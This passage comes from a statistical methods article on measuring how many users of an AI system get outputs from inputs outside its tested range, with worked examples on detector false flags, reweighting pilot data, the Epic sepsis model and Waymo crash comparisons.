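Multiplying a weekly share of affected users by four does not give the monthly share, and one company's weekly figure is not comparable with another's monthly figure. The comparison is even harder in real services because a month includes occasional users who are absent from most weeks, so the denominator grows too. It helps to publish the share for two periods, using the same people for both. If the share barely rises from the shorter period to the longer one, the problem is concentrated in a fixed set of users.

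An analyst who has correctly labelled every request from a random sample of users doesn't need these models. They can divide the number of users with at least one out-of-range request by the sample size. In a sample of 2,000 users, a share of 21.9% has a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points.

### False flags accumulate

That count quickly becomes inaccurate when a detector supplies the labels. The detector in the example flags 80% of out-of-range requests and 5% of in-range ones. A person who sends 2 in-range requests has a 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% chance of getting at least one false flag. For a person who sends 32, the chance is 1 − 0.95³² = 81%.

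Suppose requests are independent, and each has a chance of being flagged, rightly or wrongly, of 12.5% for light users and 6.5% for heavy users. The detector then flags 23.4% of light users and 88.4% of heavy users at least once. That is 29.9% of all users, while 21.9% actually go out of range. If the same people always go out of range, the detector flags 24.6% of users, but only 9.2% actually go out of range.

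These figures also assume that the detector's mistakes are independent. If it misreads one person's dialect every time, that person gets many false flags, but fewer people get any. An analyst can't assume this solves the problem, because the false flags then fall on particular groups.

The correction for single requests can't fix this. Correcting each group's request share and then applying the formula for independent requests gives 21.9% whether the true answer is 21.9% or 9.2%.

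A better correction looks at the flags person by person:

1. Give each request the score (flag − f) / (s − f), where the flag is 1 or 0, s is the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. In the example a flagged request scores 1.267 and an unflagged one −0.067. The scores average 1 over out-of-range requests and 0 over in-range ones.
2. For each person, multiply together one minus the score of every request. If the detector's mistakes are independent, this product averages 1 for people with no out-of-range requests and 0 for people with at least one.
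3. Average the products over all people and subtract the result from 1.

For light users, the product is 1.138 with no flags, −0.284 with one flag and 0.071 with two. If the same people always go out of range, 81.6% of light users get no flags, 11.8% get one and 6.6% get two. The average product is 0.90, so the corrected share is 10%, which is right. The same calculation gives 19% when requests are independent.

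The method is inaccurate for heavy users if the assumed false-positive rate is even slightly wrong. Suppose the true rate is 5.5% and the analyst uses 5%. Among people with no out-of-range requests, the method would wrongly count 1.3% of light users as affected, but 19% of heavy users. Few validation studies measure a false-positive rate to within half a percentage point.

For heavy users, someone has to read the flagged requests. A sample of 2,000 users sends about 10,000 requests, and the detector flags about 866 of them. Reading these removes every false flag, and the share of users who still have a confirmed flag is a lower bound on the share who send out-of-range requests. The bound is 17.9% if requests are independent and 8.8% if the same people always send the out-of-range ones, because the detector is very unlikely to miss every out-of-range request from a person who sends many.

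To find the people the detector missed, the analyst can randomly sample 400 users with no confirmed flag and read everything they sent, about 1,600 more requests. In the independent case, about 4.9% of these users are affected, so the estimate is 17.9% + 82.1% × 4.9% = 21.9%, with a margin of about 2.4 points. The estimate requires a quarter of the reading that all 10,000 requests would take.

Phang and colleagues had the same problem inside conversations, which they counted as showing an emotional cue if any one message triggered the classifier. Longer conversations had more chances of a false trigger. As a check, they computed how often at least one trigger would turn up in a random K of a conversation's N messages. If m of the N messages triggered the classifier, that is

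adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

where C counts combinations, as before. The overall patterns stayed much the same, although the heaviest users scored relatively lower. Applied to a chatbot user with one flag in 32 requests and K = 2, the score is 2/32, or about 6%, instead of 1. This makes heavy and light users comparable, but false flags remain in the result, and it no longer counts everyone who was affected during the week.

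Labeling requests one at a time can also miss people. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes risks that show up only across several messages, or even across separate conversations that each look harmless. If the validated range depends on a person's earlier requests, whoever labels the latest request has to see the earlier ones.

### OpenAI's estimates by user and by message

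The October 2025 estimates from OpenAI can serve as a real example:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (wider definition) |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These shares cover all use on a topic, including inputs within the tested range. Much of this use may well be in range, since OpenAI tests its models on difficult conversations of these kinds, including over 1,000 about mental health.

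The figures allow a rough check for clustering. Chatterji and colleagues counted 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025, or about 26 each. If the messages showing signs of psychosis or mania came from users at random, about 0.26% of users would send one in a week. OpenAI reports 0.07%, which implies nearly four such messages per affected user, or about two to six allowing for rounding. For emotional reliance, a random spread would give 0.77% of users, but the reported share is 0.15%, which implies about five messages per affected user. The message total is a few months older than the shares, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of this size. The suicide figures don't allow the same check because their definitions differ.

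OpenAI warns that its system can't catch a useful fraction of real cases without some false positives, and the company doesn't mention correcting the published shares.

False positives could inflate the share of users far more than the share of messages. A million users send about 25.7 million messages. At OpenAI's rates for psychosis and mania, about 2,570 of those messages and 700 of those users would be flagged. If, for illustration, 500 of the flagged users each had one false flag and the other 200 were real cases with about ten flagged messages each, then 19% of the flagged messages and 71% of the flagged users would be false positives. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how close this example is to the truth.

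The company also expects the estimates to change, perhaps materially, as it refines its definitions and methods and as user behavior changes. It cautions that future measurements may not be comparable with these.

News outlets quickly turned the percentages into headcounts. Futurism, a technology news site, used OpenAI's count of 800 million weekly users and reported about 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania, which matches 0.07%. It also reported 2.4 million people confiding suicidal thoughts, but 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million. Adding the 0.15% for emotional reliance would give 2.4 million. If Futurism did this, it counted emotional reliance as suicidal thoughts and may also have counted some people twice, because OpenAI notes that some users appear in more than one risk category.

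NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the same 0.15% to 900 million users and got over 1.35 million people a week. NPR said the figure depended on the user count being accurate. But the share was ten months old by then, and OpenAI had since changed its models and had said the estimate might shift. A headcount should use a share and a user total from the same period.

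### People who never sent a request

In many systems, the people most affected aren't users. A hospital's software sends a patient's record to a sepsis model, an employer uploads job applications to a screening tool, and a delivery robot's camera films people walking past. The formulas for the three shares still work if person i is the person the output is about, nᵢ is the number of outputs about that person, and kᵢ is the number of those outputs that are based on out-of-range inputs.

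The difficult part is finding an identifier for each person. The hospital data that Pal and colleagues used for blind-spot mass list admissions, so a patient admitted three times counts three times. A patient number would fix this. Job applicants are harder to identify, because someone who applies to 20 employers may go through the same screening product 20 times. If the product was never tested on CVs like theirs, each employer will record one affected applicant, and only the vendor could discover that all 20 records belong to the same person.

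Passers-by have no identifier, and face recognition isn't worth adding just to count them. An analyst can stop people on a random sample of passes and ask how many times a week they walk past the robot. Each sampled pass gets a weight of one divided by the answer, as each request did in estimating the mean personal share. If the robot records 60,000 passes a week and the weights average 0.2, about 12,000 different people walked past it. When passes are out of range because of something that stays with a person, such as using a type of wheelchair missing from the tests, the analyst can estimate the number of people affected by adding up the weights of only the out-of-range passes and scaling the total from the sample to all passes.

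One account can also represent many people. Suppose the chatbot's 20,000 heavy users are clinic staff, and each asks two questions a week about each of 16 patients. The service then reaches 320,000 patients through staff and 180,000 light users who ask for themselves, for a total of 500,000 people. If requests are independent, 1 − 0.98² = 3.96% of the clinic patients, or about 12,700, have at least one question that falls outside the tested range. The total number of people affected rises from 43,700 to 46,900, while the share falls from 21.9% to 9.4%. Both calculations use the same request log, so a report has to specify whether it counts account holders or the people their questions are about.

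If an account's owner won't give patient-level data, the analyst can still set upper and lower limits on the number of patients affected. Suppose a hospital account has 50,000 patients and 2,000 out-of-range requests. If each request concerns one patient, at most 2,000 patients were affected. If the hospital can also confirm that no patient was the subject of more than 10 requests, at least 200 were affected. A request about a whole ward would make the upper limit invalid, so somebody has to check for such requests.

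### Views, severity and the badly served user

Counting people is one of several ways to weight requests. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, measures content that breaks its rules by prevalence, the estimated share of all content views that go to such content. It counts views because a post may reach nobody or a million people, and it explicitly assumes that harm is proportional to the number of views. Twenty views by one person therefore count as much as one view each by 20 people.

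Prevalence, the share of views that break the rules, is the counterpart of the request share, and neither measures how many people are affected. If prevalence is 0.1% and someone sees 1,000 posts in a week, their chance of seeing at least one bad post is 63% when views are independent. It could be close to zero for most people if a few groups see nearly all of the bad content. For fake accounts, Meta weights by accounts instead of views and reports their share of monthly active accounts, whether or not anyone comes across them.

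Meta's prevalence estimates can also change when its review methods do. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the range for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changed review procedures, which altered how people labelled the samples. The two ranges are 95% intervals, and they don't overlap. They account for the chance of drawing an unusual sample, but not for a change in what reviewers call a violation.

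Severity is another possible weight. Pal and colleagues define a version of blind-spot mass that multiplies each cell's probability by a number for how much harm a failure there would do. For the chatbot, suppose that a tenth of all requests and a fifth of out-of-range requests concern medication doses, and that a dose question weighs ten times as much as any other. The out-of-range share of the weighted total is then 136,640 / 1,900,000 = 7.2%, up from 4.88%. With a weight of 100, it would be 9.3%.

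No measurement can show whether a weight of 10 or 100 is right, and clinicians could defend either. The person who sets the weights should therefore write them down before seeing the result and publish the unweighted share next to the weighted one. Reporting dose questions separately is often clearer and lets readers decide how much worse they are.

Scoring a system by a low percentile of per-user accuracy emphasizes the people it serves badly. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, includes a task in which a model predicts the star rating of an Amazon review from its text. The training reviews come from 5,008 users and the test reviews from different ones. Because models with good average accuracy can still do badly for some people, the score is the 10th percentile of accuracy per user, which the model meets or exceeds for about nine users in ten.

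For out-of-range use, high values are bad, so the counterpart is the 90th percentile of people's own out-of-range fractions. In the chatbot example, this is 50% if requests are independent. If the same people make all the out-of-range requests, it is zero, even though 18,400 people get only untested answers. They are 9.2% of users, and the values for the highest tenth don't affect the percentile. The average over the worst-off tenth of users does include them. It is 54.5% in the independent case and 92% in the other.

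Percentiles also need many requests per person. When light users make only two requests each in a week, much of the spread between them is due to chance.

### Small groups for whom the system always fails

Even an accurate count of affected people gives the same weight to someone with one out-of-range request as to someone whose requests are all out of range. Suppose 1,000 of the chatbot's light users write only in Tagalog, and nobody has tested the chatbot in Tagalog. Every answer they get is out of range, but they are only 0.5% of users and about 2% of the people affected in a week. If an operator tested the chatbot in Tagalog and it did well, the ever-affected share would fall by half a percentage point. Testing whatever puts heavy users out of range could lower that share by up to 4.8 points, although an affected heavy user averages only 1.3 out-of-range requests out of 32.

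An operator who wants a better number will therefore help the Tagalog speakers last. The mean personal share gives them somewhat more weight, since each of them counts in full and a heavy user with one out-of-range request counts as only 1/32. But fixing their problem still lowers the mean by only half a point. A small group has little influence on any average over all users, however badly the system serves it. Phang and colleagues drew a similar lesson from their heavy users and urged attention to specific populations as well as the whole platform.

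The usual reply is to keep the headcount and publish the same shares for each group, along with the figure for the worst-served group. The overall share describes the size of the problem, and the worst group's share shows whether a few people face it all the time. In the example, the out-of-range share of requests is 100% for Tagalog speakers, 9.5% for other light users and 2% for heavy users.

Small groups are hard to measure. A random sample of 2,000 users will include about 10 of the Tagalog speakers. If all 10 are affected, the analyst can be 95% confident only that at least 74% of the group is. Picking out the worst of many small groups adds another error. If 40 groups each have 10 sampled people and a true ever-affected share of 21.9%, there is about an 85% chance that at least one group will show half or more of its sampled people affected by luck alone. The analyst should choose the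 groups in advance, sample more people from the small ones, and measure the worst group again with new data before reporting the result.

Privacy rules can remove the same groups from the results. If an operator reports only on groups of at least 100 people, the minimum used in the study by Chatterji and colleagues, it can still release the worst figure among those groups, but a group of 60 will be left out.

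Nobody can list beforehand every group that a system always fails, because the members may share a combination of features that no one thought to record, such as an old phone and a regional spelling. An analyst can still look for these people by searching for users whose requests are nearly all out of range over a longer period, such as four weeks. A light user sends 8 requests in that time. If each request has an independent 10% chance of being out of range, the chance that all 8 are is one in 100 million, so anyone with such a record almost certainly has a lasting problem.

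The detector's mistakes make the results less precise but still usable. If flags are independent at the rates above, a search for light users with at least 6 flags in 8 requests finds about 800 of the 1,000 Tagalog speakers and fewer than 20 other people. The analyst, or software if the conversations are private, can then identify what those users have in common and add that group to the list for the next report.

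## Correct for differences between the test population and the users

The counts of people so far came from samples of the chatbot's real users. Before launch, and sometimes afterwards, an analyst has data only from a test population, meaning the people who took part in a pilot or supplied the test inputs. The out-of-range share in this population can differ from the share among real users, even if every request in the pilot is labeled correctly. Reweighting the pilot data can correct part of the error if the analyst knows how the two populations differ.

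### How test populations differ from users

Volunteers for a health chatbot's pilot are probably more comfortable with technology than the average patient. Early adopters can also differ from later users, as Hicke and Tomlinson found on Bing Copilot. Staff testers know what the product is for and tend to phrase questions the way its developers expect. A pilot in one hospital includes only the patients who go there.

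To find failures, developers deliberately give some test sets a higher share of hard cases than real use has, as OpenAI does with its difficult conversations about mental health. Suppose half of a test set is hostile requests, on which the system fails 30% of the time, and half is ordinary requests, on which it fails 2% of the time. The failure rate on the whole set is 16%. If only 1% of real requests are hostile, the failure rate in real use is 1% × 30% + 99% × 2% ≈ 2.3%.

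### Post-stratification

The same arithmetic works for people. Suppose that the operator of the patient-information chatbot runs a pilot with 1,000 light users and 1,000 heavy users. On average, 10% of a light user's requests and 2% of a heavy user's are out of range, so the mean personal share in the pilot is 6.0%. But 90% of the real users are light users. Post-stratification replaces the pilot's mix with the real one:

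90% × 10% + 10% × 2% = 9.2%

To calculate the request share, the analyst weights each group by its share of requests instead of its share of people. Light users send 36% of requests, so the result is 36% × 10% + 64% × 2% = 4.88%.

The calculation requires the real size of each group. The operator can get this from usage records after launch, but has to guess before then. If the operator expects 80% light users instead of 90%, the estimate is 8.4%. The groups also have to be defined by a feature recorded for both the test population and the users, and they only help if the out-of-range share differs from group to group. Weighting by a feature unrelated to being out of range makes the estimate less precise without correcting it.

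The loss of precision comes from the unequal weights. Light users make up 90% of real users and 50% of the pilot, so each one gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, while each heavy user gets 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for the size of an equally weighted sample that would be about as precise:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

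The pilot's effective sample size is 2,000² / (1,000 × 1.8² + 1,000 × 0.2²) = 4,000,000 / 3,280, or about 1,220 people. It is about 780 lower than the actual sample of 2,000 because the pilot recruited too many heavy users.

Kish's formula assumes that results vary equally within every group, but light users' fractions vary more because each comes from only two requests. With the within-user correlation of 0.3 from the sampling example, the margin of error on the 9.2% estimate is 1.35 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for a random sample of 2,000 users. The pilot is therefore as precise as a random sample of about 1,135 users, slightly fewer than the formula gives.

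The effective sample size falls steeply as heavy users make up more of the pilot. If 1,900 of the 2,000 participants were heavy users, the 100 light users would each have a weight of 18, and the effective sample size would be 123.

### Importance weighting

Post-stratification works best with a few groups that each have plenty of members. Importance weighting extends it to many features at once, including continuous ones such as age. If x stands for everything recorded about a person or a request, its weight is

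w(x) = p_use(x) / p_test(x)

which is how many times more common x is in real use than in the tests. The estimate is the weighted average of the test results, Σ w(xᵢ)·yᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ), where yᵢ might be a person's out-of-range fraction, or 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. An x turns up in the tests with frequency p_test(x), and multiplying that by w(x) gives p_use(x), its frequency in real use.

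With many features, nobody can count how often each combination occurs. An analyst can get the weights from a domain classifier instead, the kind that learns to tell test data from deployment data. If c(x) is the probability it gives that x came from deployment, then

w(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x)) × (number of test examples / number of deployment examples)

Suppose the analyst mixes the 2,000 pilot participants with 2,000 random real users. The mixture contains 2,800 light users, of whom 1,800 are real users, so a good classifier gives light users a c of 64.3%. The weight is 64.3 / 35.7 = 1.8, as before. For heavy users, c is 200 / 1,200 = 16.7%, and the weight is 0.2.

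*Towards Virtual Clinical Trials of Radiology AI with Conditional Generative Modeling* (2025) uses this formula to estimate a model's average error in a new population. Its classifier is a random forest of 100 decision trees, and c is the fraction of trees that vote for the new population. The classifier separated the two populations with 83% accuracy on one task and 90% on another. High accuracy is a problem here because the weights become more unequal as the populations become easier to separate. If all 100 trees place a test case in the new population, c is 1 and the formula divides by zero.

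Large weights are sensitive to small errors in the classifier's probability, c. When c is 99%, the odds, which set the weight, are 99 to 1. At 99.5% they are 199 to 1, so an error of half a percentage point roughly doubles the weight.

One remedy is the relative density ratio, which *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses because ordinary weights can grow without limit where test data are thin. It replaces w with

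w / (αw + 1 − α)

which can never exceed 1/α. In the lopsided pilot with 1,900 heavy users, setting α to 0.1 cuts a light user's weight from 18 to 6.7 and raises the effective sample size from 123 to 176. It also lowers the estimate from 9.2% to 8.0%, because light users no longer count in full. The analyst is trading random error for a known bias, so both estimates belong in the report.

### Mandoline and later methods

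Importance weighting works poorly on text and images because they have too many features. In *Mandoline* (2021), Chen, Goel and colleagues have the person running the comparison choose what matters by writing slicing functions. These are yes-or-no questions about an input, such as whether a product review contains the word "not". The method then compares the test and deployment data only on the answers.

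Irrelevant features can make a classifier's weights unusable. Suppose the chatbot's pilot ran in March and the real use is from June. A classifier given the date will separate the two perfectly and leave no usable weights, even if the date has no bearing on which requests are out of range. Using slices that aren't defined by date avoids this problem.

Ten yes-or-no slices create 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible groups, too many for post-stratification. Mandoline instead fits one coefficient per slice, plus one for each pair that the user marks as correlated, and computes every group's weight from these coefficients. It fits them so that the reweighted test data match the deployment data as closely as possible. The user can also specify how often each slicing function is wrong. To avoid fitting the weights to chance patterns, Mandoline learns them on one part of the labelled data and estimates performance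 on the rest.

Chen, Goel and colleagues report that Mandoline had up to three times less error than standard importance weighting when the slices captured the whole shift, and up to two times less when the slices were noisy and incomplete. If a relevant property changed and no slice captures it, the estimate is biased no matter how much data there is.

Mandoline also assumes that the link from inputs to right answers stays the same. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) relaxes this assumption. In its hypothetical example, a model predicts which customers will leave a company. Over two years, the share who leave rises in some states and falls in others, but customers in the same state with the same outcome have much the same characteristics as before. The paper's method, SEES, searches for a small set of features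 that, together with the answers, could account for the change in the unlabelled data. It reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches.

SEES needs the other features to distinguish the possible explanations. If those features are distributed the same way whether or not a customer leaves, unlabeled new data can't show that more customers are leaving. The method also fails if too many features change at once.

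Neither method has become the standard. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists weighting by slices among several ways to estimate performance without new labels, including methods based on a model's confidence. It notes that researchers have mostly studied these methods under strong assumptions about where the change comes from, whereas in practice a changed population and faulty data can occur together. Researchers are still applying importance weighting to new problems. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) applies it to recordings when only an unrepresentative subset is labeled, and *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) uses it to predict a language model's score on a new benchmark from its results on an old one.

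### When a group is missing from the pilot

All of these methods need overlap, meaning that every kind of user or input in deployment also occurs in the test data. Weighting can make one pilot participant count for 18 people, but it can't correct for a group with no participants.

Suppose 5% of the chatbot's users belong to a group that the pilot left out, such as people under 18, and that the 9.2% holds for everyone else. The pilot contains no evidence about the missing group, whose own mean share could be anywhere from 0 to 100%:

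- lowest possible: 95% × 9.2% + 5% × 0% = 8.7%
- highest possible: 95% × 9.2% + 5% × 100% = 13.7%

A larger sample of everyone else doesn't narrow the interval, just as it doesn't when requests are missing from the usage records. Adding the pilot's margin of error widens the interval to roughly 7.5% to 15%.

An analyst who ignores the problem will report 9.2%, implicitly assuming that the missing group is like everyone else. The software may not give a warning, because it computes weights only for people who were in the pilot. The analyst can find the gap by listing the real users' groups and looking for any with no pilot participants. With a domain classifier, the analyst can run it on real users and look for any whose predicted probability of being in the pilot is close to zero.

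Extra assumptions narrow the interval. If clinicians are confident that no more than half of the missing group's requests are out of range, the upper limit drops to 11.2%. Collecting data is better, because a random sample of 100 people from the group would give its mean out-of-range share to within 10 percentage points at worst, which is half a point in the overall figure.

A group with very few participants is almost as much of a problem as a missing one. If five people in the pilot represent 5% of all users, changing one person's fraction from 0 to 100% would move the estimate by a full percentage point, for example from 9.2% to 10.2%.

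### When the pilot's users behave differently

Reweighting also requires that light users in the pilot have the same average out-of-range fraction as light users in general, and likewise for heavy users. For error rates, it requires that the system do equally well on test cases and real inputs with the same recorded features.

Volunteers can easily break this condition. Suppose that light users who volunteer write clearer questions than other light users, so that 6% of their requests are out of range, compared with 10% for light users overall. Post-stratification then gives 90% × 6% + 10% × 2% = 5.6%, when the true figure is 9.2%. The estimate is too low even though the group sizes are right and every group is represented, because the volunteers differ from the other light users. A pilot ten times larger would have a smaller margin of error but the same bias.

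The pilot data alone can't show whether the weights correct for the differences between volunteers and users. After launch, an analyst can test the weights by using them to predict something the operator already knows about all users, such as the share who write at night or the average length of their questions. If the predictions are wrong, the reweighted estimate of the out-of-range share is probably unreliable too. Accurate predictions are encouraging, but volunteers could still differ from users in ways that nobody recorded.

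Even the same people may ask different things later. In the first week of a pilot, they may test the chatbot with trick questions, and some will be more careful because they know researchers are watching. They may not ask about a serious diagnosis until they trust the chatbot. Reweighting people doesn't correct for these changes. Suppose 14% of light users' requests are out of range in the first week, and 10% once the novelty has worn off. An analyst who used only the first week would overstate the mean personal share by 3.6 percentage points. Comparing the early and late weeks of the pilot would show whether the share had settled.

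### The Epic sepsis model in other hospitals

In 2020, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the first version of Epic Systems' sepsis model. Epic tested that version at three sites and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for telling patients with sepsis from those without. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an independent validation. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, they found an AUROC of only 0.63. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

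Later studies confirmed that performance depended heavily on the hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pools three studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and reports an overall figure of 0.65. It attributes 99.7% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, as good as Epic's best figure.

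Differences between the patient populations are only part of the explanation. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists two other possible causes, neither of which reweighting the patients would fix. The model's first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, although doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis. Epic had also compared the model's predictions with labels that didn't follow clinical criteria.

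Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong and colleagues followed it through 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. The old version kept running in the background, and the new one did better at every site. The differences between sites were still large:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
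|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which it catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis flagged at that score | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis among encounters analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Median number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |

Reweighting by too few features can leave a large error, as these figures show. If Michigan had relied on MetroHealth's results and corrected them only for its own higher rate of sepsis, it would have expected the model to flag 60% of the 4.1% of patients with sepsis and 4% of the rest, so about 39% of flagged patients would have sepsis. The real figure was 13%, because the model flagged patients without sepsis four times as often at Michigan as at MetroHealth. Patients without sepsis differ between hospitals.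 Michigan's patients stay longer and get many more scores, which gives each of them more chances of a false alert, and they may also be sicker.

The study also had a gap in overlap. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from a patient's first hour if a blood count wasn't yet available. They had to exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour but before a blood count was available, who made up 30.1% of all sepsis encounters at Michigan. If the hospital also ignores such scores, the model gives useful warning in 60% of the remaining 69.9%, or about 42% of all sepsis cases.

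Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to run its own validation. Epic told them that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 organizations were still using the old one.

### Human crash rates where Waymo drives

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compares its crash rate with that of human drivers. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that dividing crashes by miles isn't enough to make the comparison fair, because crash rates also depend on where and under what conditions the miles were driven. Waymo's cars go where passengers want to go, which is more often a commercial district than a quiet suburb.

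Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, all of them Waymo employees, reweighted the human crash rate to match. They divided three counties into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and computed

benchmark = Σ (Waymo's miles in cell × human crash rate in cell) / Σ (Waymo's miles in cell)

This is post-stratification with places as the groups. Human drivers are the test population, and the weights come from Waymo's 21.9 million driverless miles up to June 2024. The human data cover nearly all the places Waymo drove, since only about 0.01% of its miles were in places without data on human traffic.

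The adjustment raised the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers in San Francisco from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, an increase of 38%. It raised the rate by 14% in the Phoenix area and 21% in Los Angeles. It made no clear difference to the rate of crashes with serious injuries in Los Angeles.

Chen, Scanlon and colleagues made a separate adjustment for time of day, using traffic data for San Francisco from 2016:

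| Time of day | Waymo's miles | Human miles | Human crash rate (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 am – 6 am | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.31 |
| 6 am – 9 am | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.66 |
| 9 am – 3:30 pm | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.96 |
| 3:30 pm – 6:30 pm | 29.2% | 20.4% | 0.99 |
| 6:30 pm – 3 am | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.25 |

Weighting the last column by Waymo's miles gives 1.08, and weighting it by human miles gives 1.00. Humans who drove at Waymo's hours would therefore crash about 8% more often. The published figure is 7%, and rounding probably explains the difference. The last period combines early evening with the hours after midnight. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues warn that groups this coarse can hide part of the effect.

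The weights also changed as the service grew. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes, so the adjustment initially lowered the human crash rate. It raised the rate after the service expanded to the busier northeast of the city. Near Phoenix, the human rate needed almost no adjustment when an early fleet was confined to the suburb of Chandler. A correction factor calculated from either pilot would have been wrong for later use.

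*Do time of day and day of week matter*, a newer study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, adjusts for place, hour and day of the week together. It compares 127 million Waymo miles, up to September 2025, with human driving in four counties. Between midnight and 4 am, human crash rates were 2 to 6 times the average. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) adds that those hours account for only 1.5% of human miles, and that Waymo's fleet does four times as large a share of its driving overnight. If humans drove in Waymo's mix of places and times, they would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as humans do overall, depending on the type of crash.

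Compared with this adjusted rate, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries. Without the adjustment, the reduction would be between 69% and 75%, so most of the advantage doesn't depend on the choice of weights.

An independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) supports this. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read crash reports and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below the human rate. They used human rates for whole urban areas at all hours, without reweighting them. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin, where there were few crashes. If Waymo's cars spend more time than human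 drivers in the riskier parts of San Francisco, the 35% understates the difference there. The Waymo studies count other kinds of crashes, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with these.

Waymo's public safety page now covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 and reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. It still adjusts the comparison only for location, because its source for human mileage gives annual averages. Its human crash rates also exclude freeways, but Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues have since calculated separate freeway rates in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*.

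Place and time don't cover every difference between the two kinds of driving. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the severity of driverless and human crashes, covering all US operators of driverless cars. Someone was hurt in 28% of 167 driverless crashes, compared with 66% of human ones. But 87 of the driverless cars had nobody inside to injure. When the driverless car had passengers, someone was hurt in 44% of crashes, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap. Weighting the human crashes can't correct for this, because every human-driven car has someone in it. Jang therefore compares only occupied cars, but warns that trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route, time and speed.

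## Find out what out-of-range inputs do to errors

The system may handle many out-of-range inputs well, so the out-of-range share doesn't measure how often it is wrong. To calculate an error rate from the share, an analyst also needs the system's error rates inside and outside the validated range.

### From the share to an error rate

Let π be the out-of-range share, e_in the error rate inside the range and e_out the error rate outside it. Then

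error rate = (1 − π)·e_in + π·e_out = e_in + π·(e_out − e_in)

Suppose the patient-information chatbot answers 3% of in-range requests and 15% of out-of-range requests wrongly. Both rates are invented.

| | Per request | Everyone counts once |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-range share | 4.88% | 9.2% |
| Error rate at 3% and 15% | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| Error rate if no out-of-range answer is wrong | 2.9% | 2.7% |
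| Error rate if every out-of-range answer is wrong | 7.7% | 11.9% |

The right-hand column averages each person's own error rate. It assumes that the 3% and 15% hold for light and heavy users alike.

Out-of-range requests make up a twentieth of the total but produce about a fifth of the wrong answers, 7,320 out of 35,856 a week. The other four-fifths come from inputs that the tests covered. Cutting the in-range error rate from 3% to 2.4% would prevent about as many wrong answers as bringing the out-of-range rate all the way down to 3%. And if the two rates were equal to begin with, the share would have no effect on errors at all. (Even the error rate isn't a measure of harm, since it counts a wrong visiting hour and a wrong dose equally.)

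The last row of the table is the kind of bound that Kläs and colleagues use in safety arguments. They assume that the system fails on every input outside its intended scope, because such inputs are endlessly varied and nobody can test a representative sample of them in advance. For inputs inside the scope, they take the highest failure rate compatible with the test results. An analyst can treat the validated range the same way.

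The bound requires no knowledge of how the system behaves outside the range, but it can be far above the actual error rate. In the example, it is twice the actual rate per request and almost three times the actual rate with people weighted equally.

### Runtime checks lower the bound

A failure does less damage if something catches it while the system is running. In the stop-sign example from Kläs and colleagues, a car's sign detector may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs without giving a warning, and the developers want 99.99% confidence that it meets this target. The next table shows the highest in-scope miss rate that the tests don't have to rule out. Each row adds one consideration to those above it.

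| What the calculation includes | Highest in-scope miss rate allowed |
|---|---|
| The detector never leaves its scope | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of use is out of scope, and all of it fails | 0.15% |
| A monitor catches at least 30% of in-scope misses | 0.21% |
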